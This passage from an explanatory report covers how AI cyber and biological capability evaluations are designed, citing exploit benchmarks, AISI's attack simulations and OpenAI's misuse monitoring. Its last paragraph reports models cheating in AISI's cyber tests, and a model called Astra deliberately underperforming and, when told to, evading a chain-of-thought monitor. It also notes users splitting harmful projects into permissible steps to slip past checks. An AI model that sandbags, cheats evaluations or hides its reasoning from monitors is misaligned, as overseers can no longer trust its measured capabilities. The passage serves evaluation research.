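Tests of whole tasks can reveal routes that the designers did not expect. ExploitGym, another test of exploit development, contains 898 known flaws and gives no credit for partial progress. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved unauthorised code execution through the intended flaw in 157 tasks and through a different weakness in another 69. A test that checked only the steps of the intended route would have missed those 69 successes, which would be just as useful to an attacker.

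Whole tasks also test whether a model can pass results from one step to the next, notice its mistakes and change its plan. But a failure can be hard to interpret. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete the simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. By May, a newer version had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

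Testing the later steps separately could have given some warning. ExploitBench gave such a warning with Opus 4.6, which made progress inside the sandbox before any model could finish an exploit on the shared setup.

Testing the parts of a task separately also shows more clearly what a model adds to a person's abilities. If a model fails at one stage of a biological protocol, an expert may be able to do that stage without help. Most of Anthropic's experts developed plans with Mythos Preview that they judged to have only narrow gaps, although closing those gaps still required substantial outside expertise. The model's score on the whole task would not show which gaps a particular user could fill.

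Developers have to consider the same problem when they monitor how people use a model. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful project. OpenAI therefore assesses cyber risk for whole operations and campaigns, and has given its monitoring systems more context about users it considers high-risk. OpenAI thus acknowledges that checks on single requests can miss a hazardous combination, but it does not say how often that happens.

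Both kinds of test also assume that the model does the task honestly and as well as it can. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is, in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Models can also hide capabilities by deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform, so it has to rely on other evidence that Astra does not do so without instructions.
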